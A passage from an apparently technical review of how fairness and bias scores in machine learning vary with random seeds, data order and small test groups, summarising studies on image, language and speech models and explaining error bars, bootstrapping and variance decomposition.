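| Original | 0.0101 ± 0.0040 | 0.0009 ± 0.0017 | 0.0267 ± 0.0127 |
| Noisy mask | 0.0141 ± 0.0080 | −0.0042 ± 0.0014 | 0.0425 ± 0.0089 |
| Full mask | 0.0193 ± 0.0055 | −0.0051 ± 0.0019 | 0.0491 ± 0.0092 |

When the person is hidden, gender has less influence on which objects the model predicts, so A→T falls. The model has to predict gender from the surrounding objects, so T→A rises. The 2017 metric combines the two and shows only an increase.

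The intervals for the noisy and full masks overlap in every column, so the experiment does not clearly show that covering people completely has more effect than obscuring them. For the original photographs, the A→T interval includes zero, so five runs could not establish whether the network amplified bias in that direction.

Wang and Russakovsky examined the problem more directly with CelebA, a collection of celebrity face photographs. The networks predicted whether a person was young or whether they had a big nose. In the data, women are more often young and men more often have a big nose. They trained three network designs (ResNet18, AlexNet and VGG16) five times each on the dataset's standard split, so runs of the same design differ only through training variance. All the networks started from weights pretrained on a large general image collection, which probably made the runs more alike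 than training from random weights would have.

They also set each cut-off so that a model predicted a label about as often as it occurred in the training data. Making the same adjustment to the gender predictions from the 2017 study lowered the old metric from 0.040 to 0.001 without any retraining.

The three architectures ranked in a consistent order on average precision, an accuracy measure based on how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, but not on either fairness measure. Their confidence intervals overlapped for both the false positive rate difference and bias amplification, and Wang and Russakovsky declined to say which architecture was fairer. Someone who had trained each network only once would still have got three different bias scores and could easily have published a ranking.

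In a second experiment, Wang and Russakovsky varied the ratio of majority images, such as young women and older men, to minority images, such as older women and young men. This time the differences in bias amplification were large enough, compared with the confidence intervals, to conclude that the ratio affects it. So fairness comparisons can still detect large effects, even though noise hides small ones.

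The comparison of architectures is weaker evidence that fairness scores are noisier than accuracy. A ranking is stable only if the differences between architectures are large relative to the differences between runs. The three architectures may have differed more in accuracy than in fairness, and overlapping intervals from five runs do not prove that they are equally fair. *Uncertainty in Fairness Assessment* (2023) supports the broader claim with ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten parts and tests on each in turn. Fairness metrics varied more than performance metrics across the ten tests, but each test used different people as well as a different model, so the result combines training variance with sampling variance.

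Wang and Russakovsky attribute the variation to the Rashomon effect, which arises because standard training rewards only accuracy or something close to it. To address the same problem, D'Amour and colleagues had called for more detailed requirements for each application, which would rule out some of the equally accurate models. Wang and Russakovsky reply that this may not always be feasible, but that researchers can add error bars immediately.

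### How many papers report error bars

This call for error bars had partial precedents. Wang and Russakovsky cite Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2019) as earlier advocates of transparency about equally good models, and Friedler and colleagues (2019) for varying the split between training and test data. Wang and Russakovsky added a specific demand for error bars on fairness metrics and counted the papers that did not meet it.

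For the count, they searched Google Scholar for papers since 2015 with "fair", "fairness" or "bias" as keywords. They took the 25 most relevant results from each of three leading conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and FAccT) and removed papers that were off topic or had no results for which error bars would make sense. Of the 48 papers left, 25 (52%) reported a fairness metric without error bars.

The rule was strict, since a single table or graph without error bars was enough to put a paper among the 25, even if it showed averages over several runs. But Wang and Russakovsky chose these conferences because they expected better reporting there than elsewhere. The sample was also small and came from a search engine's relevance ranking, so 52% is a rough figure for prominent papers rather than an estimate for the whole field.

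The nearest later count, in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026), covers hiring tools. Of its 28 sets of fairness results, 21 (75%) gave no measure of variability. Only four gave one for every result, so about 24 would fail the stricter rule from 2021. This count covers a different and narrower group of studies, so it doesn't show that reporting has got worse, but it suggests that the problem remains.

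Papers in other areas of machine learning also often omit error bars. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 papers that introduced tests for language models and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025) surveyed papers from a leading medical imaging conference in 2023 and found that more than half gave no estimate of uncertainty in performance.

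The checklist in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) requires authors to state whether they report error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests, at least for the experiments that support a paper's main claims. They must also state which source of variation the error bars capture, such as the starting weights or the split between training and test data.

That second instruction matters because error bars can come from very different procedures. For a model that comes out the same every time it is trained, Wang and Russakovsky suggest bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the test set to imitate testing on other people. Those bars show sampling variance. A researcher could also put them around the score of a single neural network, and they would look just like the bars from five training runs, but they would not show how much the score might change if someone trained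 the network again.

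## How far bias scores move when a model is retrained, and why

Wang and Russakovsky trained each network five times, which was enough to show that bias scores vary between runs, but not how widely or why. Other researchers have trained the same kind of model 16, 25, 50 or 100 times. They mostly found that bias scores moved more than accuracy, sometimes much more, though a few scores hardly moved. They disagree about which random choice is responsible.

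### Sixteen runs with every seed fixed

In 2021, Qian and colleagues measured the variation that remains when every seed stays the same. They reproduced 27 training techniques from four papers on fairness in image classification, of which five were baselines with no correction for bias and 22 were methods meant to reduce it. They trained each one 16 times with the same data, starting weights and data order, so only the software could make the runs differ. They then scored all 432 models on seven bias metrics.

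The score that moved most was the demographic parity gap of a face classifier trained on CelebA with a penalty intended to reduce bias. Across runs with the same recipe and seed, the gap ranged from 27.3 to 39.9 points, a difference of 12.6 points. The standard deviation was 2.9 points, so most runs were much closer together than the two extremes.

Qian and colleagues contrast the 12.6 points with the 2.9-point range in accuracy that Pham and colleagues had earlier found from the same cause. The comparison is rough because both figures are maximums from different networks, and 12.6 is the largest value among 189 combinations of technique and metric. The comparison also doesn't show how stable this face classifier's accuracy was.

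The variation can also reverse a comparison between methods. One technique, gradient reversal, trains a network to keep its internal signals from revealing the protected attribute. In one run its bias amplification score was 6.1%, which looked like an improvement on the 7.8% from one run of the baseline. Over all 16 runs, however, it averaged 8.7% and the baseline averaged 7.4%, so it made the bias worse. Comparing single runs could have led to this mistake in 14 of 154 comparisons between a corrective method and its baseline. In 36 of the 103 comparisons where a method did reduce bias, its scores also varied more between runs than the baseline's.

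### Small groups in X-rays and face photographs

In *Model Selection's Disparate Impact in Real-World Deep Learning Applications* (2021), Forde, Cooper and colleagues trained CheXNet, a network that detects signs of disease in chest X-rays, 50 times. Every run started from the same pretrained weights, and only the order of the training images changed. For each sign, they measured overall performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the sign above a random patient without it. AUC varied by at most 0.0227 across the 50 models. The difference between men's and women's true positive rates varied by up to 0.2258, about ten times as much.

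Some of that contrast comes from how Forde and colleagues measured it. AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients, while a true positive rate also depends on a cut-off, which they set separately for each model. A lower cut-off raises the rate for both sexes, but not always equally, so part of the change in the gap may come from changes in the cut-off. They also included any sign with more than 50 test examples for each sex, and in a group close to that size, one more missed patient lowers the rate by about two percentage points.

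A hospital that chose among these 50 models by AUC would see almost no difference between them, and could pick one that missed many more female patients than another would have. Forde and colleagues therefore argue that choosing a model after training can itself introduce bias.

Later work varied the training settings as well as the seed. *An Empirical Investigation into Benchmarking Model Multiplicity for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Ganesh, 2023) proposed recording the results in "multiplicity sheets", tables with the seeds along one side and the settings along the other. The sheets also give the largest difference between scores in each row and column, so a reader can compare the effect of changing the seed with the effect of changing the settings.

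Ganesh trained 65 networks to classify the perceived gender of people in UTKFace, a collection of face photographs. The networks differed in random seed, learning rate (the size of each training adjustment), batch size, optimizer, architecture and the random alterations to the images. All used the same split between training and test data.

| Test photographs | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Range |
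|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 92.05% | 93.17% | 1.12 points |
| Older Asian people | 88.46% | 98.08% | 9.62 points |

For Asian people of all ages, the range was 3.24 points. Seeds and settings affected overall accuracy about equally, but the seed affected accuracy on Asian faces more than any setting did, so a developer who tuned the settings and used the first seed would leave the larger influence to chance.

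The two figures for older Asian people match 46 and 51 correct answers out of 52. If the group was that small, the range of almost ten points comes from five photographs. The models do classify those photographs differently, but another 52 photographs could easily produce a narrower or wider range.

### Early language models

BERT is an early language model from Google, and most research on it used the one version Google released. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained BERT from scratch 25 times, each time with different starting weights and a different order of training text. Each run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's specialised chips.

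They then used each BERT in systems that work out whom a pronoun refers to, and tested these on sentences about 60 occupations. Their bias score is the correlation between a system's tendency to link an occupation with "he" or "she" and the actual shares of men and women in that occupation in the United States. A score of zero means the two are unrelated. Accuracy was 62.6%, give or take 1.2 points, while the correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the pretraining seed.

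The two measures have different scales, so we can't tell from these figures how many times more one varies than the other. But a correlation of 0.1 is close to no relationship while 0.7 is strong, so two research teams that each had one of these BERTs could have described the same training method in opposite ways. Some of the variation came from training the five pronoun systems for each BERT, but the pretraining seed also contributed a lot.

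Sellam and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias by training each of the 25 models further on text with gendered pronouns randomly swapped. The average correlation fell from 0.423 to 0.261. The new scores ran from 0.0 to 0.4 and overlapped with the old ones, so someone comparing two unrelated models, one from before the extra training and one from after, could have missed the improvement or even concluded that bias had increased. Comparing each model with its own earlier version showed a reduction for most seeds (p = 0.001).

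They then trained 25 new models from scratch on the swapped text. The average was lower again, at 0.192, but after allowing for the choice of both seeds and occupations, they could not rule out chance (p = 0.132). If they had allowed only for the seeds, the difference would have looked convincing (p = 0.005).

In *Your fairness may vary*, Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021) studied toxic comment detection, a task with a more direct use. They fine-tuned 14 language models with between 12 million and 400 million parameters (adjustable numbers) on comments about news articles and on posts from Twitter and Gab. The groups they compared are texts rather than people, such as texts that mention religion and texts that don't. The bias score is the larger of two gaps between the groups, one in true positive rate and the other in false positive rate. A high false positive rate for texts about religion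 would mean that the system often removes harmless discussion of religion.

When Baldini and colleagues changed the random starting point, fairness could vary even more than accuracy. Model size explained little of the variation, although other researchers had argued that larger models would be more biased. But on some tasks, adding training data kept improving fairness after accuracy had levelled off, so a developer who stopped once accuracy was good enough could end up with a less fair model.

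These language models are tiny by 2026 standards, and the researchers trained them further for one narrow task, so the widths of their bias-score ranges are a poor guide to current chatbots. Researchers still raise the same concern in newer work, including the 2026 study of speech recognition by Ginjala and colleagues.

### Data order and starting weights

A new seed usually changes several things at once. Ganesh and colleagues separated two of them, the starting weights and the order of the training data. Their main task was ACSIncome, which predicts whether a person's income is above $50,000 from ten facts such as age, education and occupation. The data cover 195,665 people in California in 2018, and the groups compared are women and men.

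They trained a small network for 300 epochs, or passes through the training data. They did this 50 times varying both the weights and the data order, 50 times varying only the weights, and 50 times varying only the data order. Runs with the same data order got the same shuffle at epoch 1, the same new shuffle at epoch 2, and so on.

The final average odds scores spread about as widely when only the data order varied as when both the data order and the weights varied, but much less when only the weights varied.

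Ganesh and colleagues also recorded average odds after every training epoch from 100 to 300, by which time accuracy had settled, and calculated the correlation between the scores from each pair of runs. The table gives the average correlation for the income data and for several variations.

| Task, metric or setting | Same data order, different weights | Same weights, different data order |
|---|---|---|
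| Income, average odds | .94 | .04 |
| Income, equal opportunity | .94 | .05 |
| Income, demographic parity | .96 | .03 |
| Employment, average odds | .89 | .01 |
| Smiling in CelebA photographs, average odds | .92 | .01 |
| Income, average odds, 30% dropout | .80 | .13 |

Bias scores rose and fell almost in step when two runs started from different weights but trained on the data in the same order. When the starting weights were identical and the order differed, the scores were almost uncorrelated. These correlations compare whole curves, so they don't measure how far the scores moved. The spread of the final scores does, and it also points to data order as the source of the variation.

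### How the last batches change a group's rate

The network calculates the probability that each person earns above $50,000, and predicts that they do if the probability is over a threshold such as 50%. Someone at 95% will get the same prediction after almost any small change to the weights, but the prediction for someone at 51% may change.

Predictions near the threshold are more common in small groups. In the income data, high-earning women are the smallest of the four groups defined by sex and income. Ganesh and colleagues found that the share of people whose prediction changed at least once after epoch 100 was almost twice as high in this group as in any other. Predictions for this group were also the most uncertain under two separate methods of estimating a network's uncertainty. The least represented group also had the most changeable predictions in the employment and CelebA data, though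 small groups may be harder to predict for other reasons too.

Training moves predictions across the threshold because the software adjusts the weights after each batch of 128 people. The most recent adjustments affect the current predictions most. To test this, Ganesh and colleagues took 1,000 saved copies of the network from different runs and epochs, with a wide range of bias scores, and trained them all on the same sequence of batches. The scores grew closer together as the shared sequence got longer. After one epoch, or 1,070 batches, the copies had nearly the same score, regardless of their earlier training.

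This can change the gap between groups. Suppose a test set contains 200 high-earning women and 1,000 high-earning men, and the last few training batches happen to include unusually many low-income women. Training on those batches lowers the predicted probability of a high income for women, and ten of the high-earning women drop from 51% to 49%, so the model no longer classifies them as high earners. The true positive rate for women falls by five percentage points. Ten changed predictions among the high-earning men would have moved the men's rate by only one point.

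Overall accuracy may not change, because the same adjustments could also push ten low-earning women below the threshold, correcting their predictions and offsetting the ten new mistakes. In the next epoch the data is shuffled differently, and the predictions may move back.

Ganesh and colleagues reordered the training data and confirmed that the most recent batches cause the bias score to move. When they put batches with equal numbers of high-earning and low-earning women at the end, one epoch of training reduced bias about as well as established correction methods. When the women in the final batches included three low earners for every high earner, bias was worse than after ordinary training, while overall performance changed little. A dishonest developer could therefore make a model less fair by reordering the data, without adding or removing anyone.

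Longer training did not stabilize the bias score, which was still moving up and down after 3,000 epochs. Larger batches or smaller adjustments made training steadier, but the networks learned more slowly and did not reach the same performance.

### A different result in 2026

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, separated the effects of starting weights, data order and dropout in a larger experiment. They used five datasets and four batch sizes, and trained 100 networks for each source of randomness and another 100 with all three varying. Among the networks whose accuracy was close to the best, they counted the test cases on which at least two disagreed, but they did not measure group fairness.

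On the three tabular datasets (rows of numbers, like the income data), changing the starting weights generally caused the most disagreement. Varying everything at once caused about as much as varying the starting weights alone. On the two image datasets, the amount of disagreement depended much less on what was varied. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, networks could disagree on as many as half of the images even though the standard deviation of their accuracy was at most half a percentage point.

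This does not directly contradict the earlier finding, because models can disagree about individuals and still produce the same rate for a group. New starting weights might change many predictions in both directions, while a new data order might change fewer predictions but in the same direction. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

The two studies also trained their networks very differently. At a batch size of 128, Ganesh and colleagues adjusted their network about 320,000 times. At the same batch size, training on the spoken-letter dataset that Apicella and colleagues used would take about 4,400 adjustments, so the starting weights had much less time to lose their influence. The 2026 networks also had 50% dropout, and the table above shows that data order already dominates less at 30%.

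Data order was clearly the main cause of the variation in bias scores in the 2023 experiments, but it may not be in others. Someone who fixes the starting weights, assuming they don't matter, could underestimate the variation, so it is safer to vary everything that would change in a normal retraining.

### Using one run in place of many

If the score depends mainly on the most recent shuffle, each epoch late in training is a little like a new run. Ganesh and colleagues therefore suggested scoring the model after many epochs of one run instead of training it many times. Using 50 epochs from one run takes about a fiftieth of the computation of 50 runs.

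They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the scores of 200 separate runs at epoch 300 with the scores from epochs 100 to 300 of a single run. For each possible score, the test compares the share of each set at or below it. The largest difference between the shares was 0.07, with p = 0.712, meaning that a difference at least that large would occur about 71% of the time if both sets came from the same distribution.

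So the test found no sign of a difference, but this doesn't show that there is none. With about 200 scores in each set, the largest difference would have to reach roughly 0.14 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The test also assumes independent scores, while neighbouring epochs of one run share most of their history. In a more practical comparison, the fairest model among the last 50 epochs of one run was about as fair as the fairest among 50 separate runs.

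Estimating the variation from the late epochs of a single run requires many epochs after accuracy has settled. Baldini and colleagues fine-tuned their language models for only one to three epochs, so their runs have no comparable late epochs to sample. Many training recipes also shrink the weight updates towards zero at the end. Late epochs would then probably differ less than separate runs do, and a single run would understate the variation.

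It also can't measure the effect of anything that stays fixed throughout a run, such as the starting weights, which were the main source of disagreement in the tabular experiments of Apicella and colleagues. Ganesh and colleagues tested the substitute only on small networks, and for the CelebA photographs a much larger pretrained network had already done most of the image processing. Before using the substitute on another kind of model, a developer could train a few complete runs and check whether their final scores vary about as much as the scores from late epochs.

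### Scores that barely move

Some scores are stable because of how the metric combines its parts. Qian and colleagues trained a baseline network to recognise objects in COCO photographs, and its overall demographic parity gap varied by less than 0.1 points across 16 runs. That score averages over many kinds of object, whose changes can offset each other. Most kinds of object also appear in few photographs, which keeps the positive prediction rates and the differences between them small.

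The same 16 models look very unstable on another metric, disparate impact. For one kind of object, the score went from 0% in one run to 100%, the worst possible score, in another. Disparate impact is a ratio, so a handful of predictions about a rare object can change it completely.

A score can also be stable because the researchers repeated only a small part of the process. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied systems that predict which college students will complete their programmes, so that advisers can help those who might not. Colleges usually buy these systems and can't retrain them, so the researchers built a replica and tested corrections to its predictions. One correction fits additional models using a random method, and the researchers repeated it with 20 seeds.

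For gender and for residency (domestic or international), every group rate was the same in all 20 runs. Among the age groups, rates changed only for the 778 students of unknown age, whose false positive rate varied by 0.005. The correction changed 86 predictions in 19 of the runs and 87 in the other.

The additional models were logistic regressions, which usually have a single best solution, so randomness in training barely changes the resulting model. A neural network has many good solutions. More importantly, McConvey and colleagues did not retrain the replica itself, a large collection of decision trees, so the 20 runs don't show how retraining it would have changed the scores.

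The correction was stable but unfair. It was meant to help a disadvantaged group, but it selected the group by size and picked international students, whom the replica already predicted to succeed more often. A false positive here is a struggling student who is predicted to succeed and therefore gets no help. The correction raised the false positive rate for international students from 56.3% to 77.3% in every run.

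Even a score that never changes between runs can be very uncertain. The test data included 42 students in the unknown-gender category, and the model correctly identified 66.7% of those who went on to succeed, whichever seed the correction used. McConvey and colleagues bootstrapped the test set and got a 95% confidence interval of 44% to 88% for that rate.

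## Separating differences between models from noise in the test data

If two models trained by the same procedure get different bias scores, they may really treat the groups differently, or the difference may come from which people happened to be in the test set. Only a real difference would persist if researchers tested both models on the whole population from which those people came. This matters to a hospital or bank choosing the fairer model, because it benefits only from differences that persist among its future patients or applicants.

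### The error in a measured gap

Start with one fixed model. Suppose its true positive rate for some group is p in the population, and the test set contains n members of that group whose true outcome is positive. The measured rate then varies from one test set to another with variance p(1 − p)/n. Two groups contain different people, so their variances add, and the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is

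SE(gap) = √[p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B].

In the lending example, suppose 50 women and 1,000 men in the test set repaid their loans, and the model would approve 80% of such people in either group. Then

SE(gap) = √(0.16/50 + 0.16/1,000) ≈ 0.058.

The true gap is zero, but about one test set in 20 would show a gap of more than 11 points. The women account for 95% of the variance in the measured gap, so adding another 9,000 men would reduce the standard error only to 0.057, while adding 50 women would reduce it to 0.042.

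Combining attributes such as race, sex and age soon produces groups with very few people. In the diabetes data used in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024), almost half of the groups have fewer than 25 members. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) describes case studies in which estimates for small groups were often too uncertain to support any firm claim of unfairness. Uncertainty was also a problem in an earlier speech recognition benchmark by Ginjala and colleagues. On one dataset, they made 36 comparisons between systems for each attribute, and the 95% interval excluded zero in only five of the accent comparisons and none of the gender comparisons.

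Analysts can also estimate this error without a formula, using the bootstrap. They draw a new sample of the same size from the test set at random, putting each person back before the next draw, so some people appear more than once and others not at all. They compute the gap in this new sample, repeat the procedure about a thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

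### What seeds and bootstraps each leave out

Retraining adds another source of variation. Write G for the gap that researchers measure when they train a random model h and test it on a random test set S. By the law of total variance,

Var(G) = Var_h(E_S[G]) + E_h[Var_S(G)].

Here E_S[G] is one model's average gap over all possible test sets, which is its true gap in the population. The equation therefore adds the variance of the true gaps to the average sampling variance of a single model. The same total also splits the other way:

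Var(G) = Var_S(E_h[G]) + E_S[Var_h(G)].

In this version, E_S[Var_h(G)] is the training variance, averaged over test sets. The remaining term measures how much the average gap across all runs would change with a different test set. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) applies this second version to tests of language models.

Together, the equations imply three components. The table gives them invented sizes, in squared percentage points, for a test set like the one above.

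| Component | Total | Seen by varying the seed | Seen by bootstrapping one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| True gaps differ between models | 9 | 9 | – |
| The sample is easy or hard for every model | 24 | – | 24 |
| The sample happens to suit one model | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Variance | 43 | 19 | 34 |
| Standard deviation | 6.6 points | 4.4 points | 5.8 points |

The largest component in this example is luck that all the models share. If the 50 women happen to include unusually many borderline applicants, nearly every run will approve too few of them. Training another thousand models would not reveal the problem, because they would all be tested on the same 50 women. Wang criticises error bars from repeated runs on fixed questions for this reason. Bootstrapping one model captures the shared luck but misses the differences between runs. Adding the two variances would also be wrong, since it would count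 the luck specific to one model twice and give 53 instead of 43.

### Comparing models on the same people

Sampling error from a shared test set matters less when comparing models with each other. Suppose run 1 approves 40 of the 50 women who repaid and run 2 approves 44. If each run had been tested on its own sample of 50, the difference of 8 percentage points would have a standard error of 7.3 points. But both runs scored the same women and disagreed about only six of them. Run 2 approved five whom run 1 rejected, and run 1 approved one whom run 2 rejected. The other 44 women add nothing to the difference, so the standard error falls to 4.8 points.

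Even so, six tosses of a fair coin would split five to one or six to zero about 22% of the time, so these 50 women are too few to show that run 2 would treat women better in general.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this kind of paired comparison whenever two language models answer the same questions. Wang shows how much it can help, using two models tested on the same 500 programming tasks at many points in training. One model stayed ahead throughout, but when Wang resampled the tasks separately for each model, its lead was indistinguishable from noise. With paired resampling, the lead was 1.7 standard errors, and also averaging over five successive versions of each model raised it to 3.5.

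A paired test on two finished models still can't show which training method is fairer. Sellam and colleagues developed the Multi-Bootstrap to compare training methods by resampling the training seeds as well as the test items. Each round draws a set of seeds and a set of items, both with replacement, and computes the average score of the corresponding models on those items. If two methods start from the same pretrained models, each round uses the same seeds for both.

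In a comparison of two ways of training BERT on text with swapped pronouns, ignoring variation from the choice of either occupations or seeds made the evidence for a difference look too strong. Ignoring the variation from seeds gave p = 0.053 instead of 0.132.

### Jordan's case against lucky seeds

Luck specific to one model is easy to mistake for a real difference, because it changes with the seed. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, argues that it accounts for nearly all the run-to-run variation in the accuracy of ordinary image classifiers. (An earlier version of the paper had the title *Calibrated Chaos*.)

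Jordan trained a network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times, for 64 epochs each. Accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. Jordan divided the 10,000 test images into two halves to check whether some runs had produced better models. If they had, the runs that did well on one half should also have done well on the other. But the top quarter of runs on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points, and the best run on the first half was no better than average on the second.

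This happens because a run's errors on different images are almost independent. Some images are ambiguous, so perhaps 36% of runs classify one correctly and 61% another. A run's accuracy therefore behaves like the result of thousands of separate coin tosses, each with its own odds. If a share r_i of runs get image i wrong, the variance of the error rate over n images should be (1/n²) Σ r_i(1 − r_i). This predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and Jordan observed 0.149.

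Jordan also proves that the variance over seeds on a test set overestimates, on average, the variance of the true error rates. An unbiased estimate of the true variance is

n/(n − 1) × [variance of the measured error rate over runs − (1/n²) Σ r_i(1 − r_i)].

Researchers subtract the variance that independent mistakes would produce from the measured variance, and any remainder indicates real differences between models. For CIFAR-10, the corrected standard deviation is only 0.033 points, so the true variance is about a twentieth of the measured variance.

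For yes-or-no tasks, the variance in measured error rate between runs can be estimated without repeated training. Suppose that among images that a share q of runs label positive, a share q really are positive, a condition Jordan calls class-wise calibration. The runs are then wrong about these images with probability 2q(1 − q), while the variance of each result over runs is q(1 − q), half as much. So if all models had the same true error rate, the variance on a test set of n items would be the error rate divided by 2n. Jordan checked this on 511 tasks, each made by dividing the ten CIFAR-10 classes into positive and negative, and the predictions were very accurate (R² = 0.996).

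### Whether the argument holds for small groups

This kind of chance variation is much larger in a small group. If a model is wrong about 20% of a group and the calibration property holds within it, the shortcut estimates that the standard deviation across runs is 1 percentage point for 1,000 people and 4.5 points for 50. A small group's measured error rate could therefore vary widely between runs that have the same error rate in the population.

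Some of the variation in published bias scores may be noise in the test data. Among the 65 face classifiers that Ganesh trained, accuracy on older Asian people ranged over 9.6 points, apparently measured on only 52 photographs. If the average accuracy is the midpoint of that range, the formula gives a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. 65 draws from a distribution that wide would typically span about 12 points, so chance alone could explain the whole range. The chest X-ray results from Forde and colleagues raise a similar doubt, since some of their groups may have had little more than 50 patients. Their argument that choosing a model can introduce bias depends on evidence that the differences between models persist in other patients.

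But Jordan's result for overall accuracy does not rule out real differences in group gaps. Jordan proves that the variance of the true error rate equals the average covariance between mistakes on pairs of examples. Suppose one run predicts a high income for women slightly less often than another. It makes more mistakes about high-earning women and fewer about low-earning women. Across runs, mistakes within each set of women therefore covary positively, and mistakes in different sets covary negatively. These covariances can cancel, so that overall accuracy hardly changes from run to run even though the true positive rate for women really does.

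In the reordering experiment by Ganesh and colleagues, an unusual mix of women in the last training batches shifted accuracy on high earners and low earners predictably, which independent mistakes would not do. The test set was also large, at about 39,000 people. Even for a group of 4,000 with a 20% error rate, the shortcut would give a standard deviation of only half a point. This is good evidence that true gaps can differ between runs. It doesn't show how much they differ in ordinary training, since a random shuffle rarely produces batches as unbalanced as those in the experiment.

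Researchers could apply Jordan's correction to each group separately, because the proof does not depend on what counts as an error. For the true positive rate, an error would be a missed positive. Suppose the measured rate for 50 women has a standard deviation of 5 points over many runs, and the average of r_i(1 − r_i) is 0.08. Independent mistakes would account for 0.08/50 = 0.0016 of the measured variance of 0.0025, leaving a real standard deviation of about 3 points. To get the variance of the true gap, researchers would add the two groups' corrected variances and subtract twice the covariance between their measured rates. The covariance needs no correction, because the groups have no members in common.

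Jordan found two exceptions even for overall accuracy: unstable training and test data unlike the training data. When Jordan fine-tuned the larger version of BERT 1,000 times to recognise paraphrases, training was unstable and the corrected standard deviation was 2.08 points, compared with 0.21 for the smaller version. Networks trained on ImageNet photographs had a corrected standard deviation of 0.034 points on similar photographs and 0.257 on sketches. Data about people from groups that are rare in the training data may resemble this second case, though Jordan did not test it.

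### A speech recogniser trained with six seeds

Ginjala and colleagues measured training variance and sampling variance separately, testing a speech recogniser on speakers and recordings quite unlike its fine-tuning data. The recogniser, Granite-Speech-2B, has one component that encodes a recording, another that compresses the encoding into a shorter series of audio tokens, and a language model that produces the transcript. They used 460 hours of audiobooks to fine-tune the compressor and a small set of weights added to the language model. Every run started from the same released weights, so the random seed could affect only the data order and dropout.

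To judge how large the seed's effect was, they compared it with the effect of deliberately changing how much the audio was compressed. They trained the model at five compression settings, from 168 audio tokens per ten seconds of speech down to 63, and used six seeds at the standard setting. They expected coarser audio to reduce accuracy most for speakers whose speech the model already recognized poorly. They tested the models on 26,471 recordings from Fair-Speech, which are labeled by ethnicity, age, gender, first language and socioeconomic status, and on 16,398 from Common Voice, which volunteers recorded.

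Black speakers had the highest word error rate, roughly the share of words transcribed wrongly, at every compression setting. Across six seeds at the standard setting, their error rate varied by up to 4.68 points, while the 95% bootstrap interval for a single run was only 1.76 points wide.

A range over six runs and a 95% interval measure different things, and the contrast is stronger when both are converted to standard deviations. Six draws from a normal distribution typically span about 2.5 standard deviations, and a 95% interval spans 3.9, so the standard deviation is roughly 1.85 points over seeds and 0.45 points for the bootstrap. Test-data noise specific to one model is part of both variances, so it can't exceed the bootstrap variance. By this rough calculation, it makes up less than a tenth of the variance over seeds, and most of the rest reflects real differences between the models.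 *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a similar contrast for accuracy, with training variance about twice as large as the sampling error bar that researchers usually quote.

Before seeing any results, Ginjala and colleagues chose the normalized gap by ethnicity as the measure for their main comparison. This is the highest group error rate minus the lowest, divided by the overall error rate. They trained nine models, one for each combination of three compression settings and three seeds. Variation counts towards the seed if the models with a particular seed have large gaps at all three settings, and towards compression if the models at one setting have large gaps with all three seeds. The remaining variation is interaction between seed and compression, which this design cannot separate from other noise.

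| Attribute and measure | Compression | Seed |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity, normalized gap | 8.3% | 85.3% |
| Accent, normalized gap | 1.1% | 91.0% |
| Ethnicity, ratio of highest to lowest error rate | 40.6% | 53.2% |
| First language, ratio | 15.4% | 59.1% |
| Socioeconomic status, ratio | 28.0% | 46.3% |
| Gender, normalized gap | 87.5% | 9.4% |
| Age, normalized gap | 90.8% | 4.9% |

The seed mattered far more than compression for the chosen measure, but far less for gender and age. The seed's share also depends on the metric, falling to 53.2% for ethnicity when the ratio replaces the normalized gap.

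Ginjala and colleagues shuffled the seed labels within each compression setting 10,000 times and report p = 0.009 for the seed's effect on the main measure. But nine runs allow only 36 arrangements that could give different results, so shuffling those runs alone could not produce a p-value below 1/36, or about 0.028. The published figure is best treated as approximate.

The accent results provide a more direct test of whether the models differ only through luck with particular recordings. The original test set had 2,333 recordings with accent labels, and one accent had only 51. Ginjala and colleagues built a larger set of 8,998, with about 1,500 for each accent. For the ratio of highest to lowest error rate, the bootstrap interval became nine times narrower, but the standard deviation across seeds fell only from 1.273 to 1.219. If luck alone explained the differences, that standard deviation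 should have fallen sharply.

So the models really did differ, though not necessarily in how equally they treated the accents. Their accent ratios had a correlation of 0.94 with their overall error rates, and adjusting for overall accuracy left only 4% of the variance over seeds. The normalized gap by ethnicity is better evidence of a difference in fairness, because 81% of its variance remained after the same adjustment.

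The error rates of the six runs were within 0.04 points of each other on held-out audiobooks but ranged over 8.57 points on Common Voice, so ordinary validation would not have exposed the differences between them. The run with the best score on the audiobooks had the worst on Common Voice. This resembles Jordan's exception for unfamiliar test data. With dropout turned off, 78% of the standard deviation in the main measure remained, which suggests that data order was the larger cause, as in the experiments by Ganesh and colleagues.

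With 960 hours of training audio, the seed mattered less. The standard deviation due to the seed was larger than that due to compression in only six of 30 combinations of attribute and metric, down from 23, and the two were almost equal on the main measure. The amount of audio alone doesn't explain the change, because the seed's effect had grown between 100 and 460 hours, and the additional 500 hours also contained more varied speech. Training for three epochs instead of one increased the seed's effect. The study covers one family of models, in English, and all the runs started from weights that already worked well, so it provides little evidence about training from scratch.

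### Metrics that noise pushes upward

Noise makes a signed gap too high on some test sets and too low on others, so the errors cancel on average. They do not cancel in an absolute gap, which cannot go below zero. In the example with 50 women and 1,000 men, a model with no true gap would have an average absolute gap of about 4.6 points. Averaging absolute gaps over many runs would not remove this excess.

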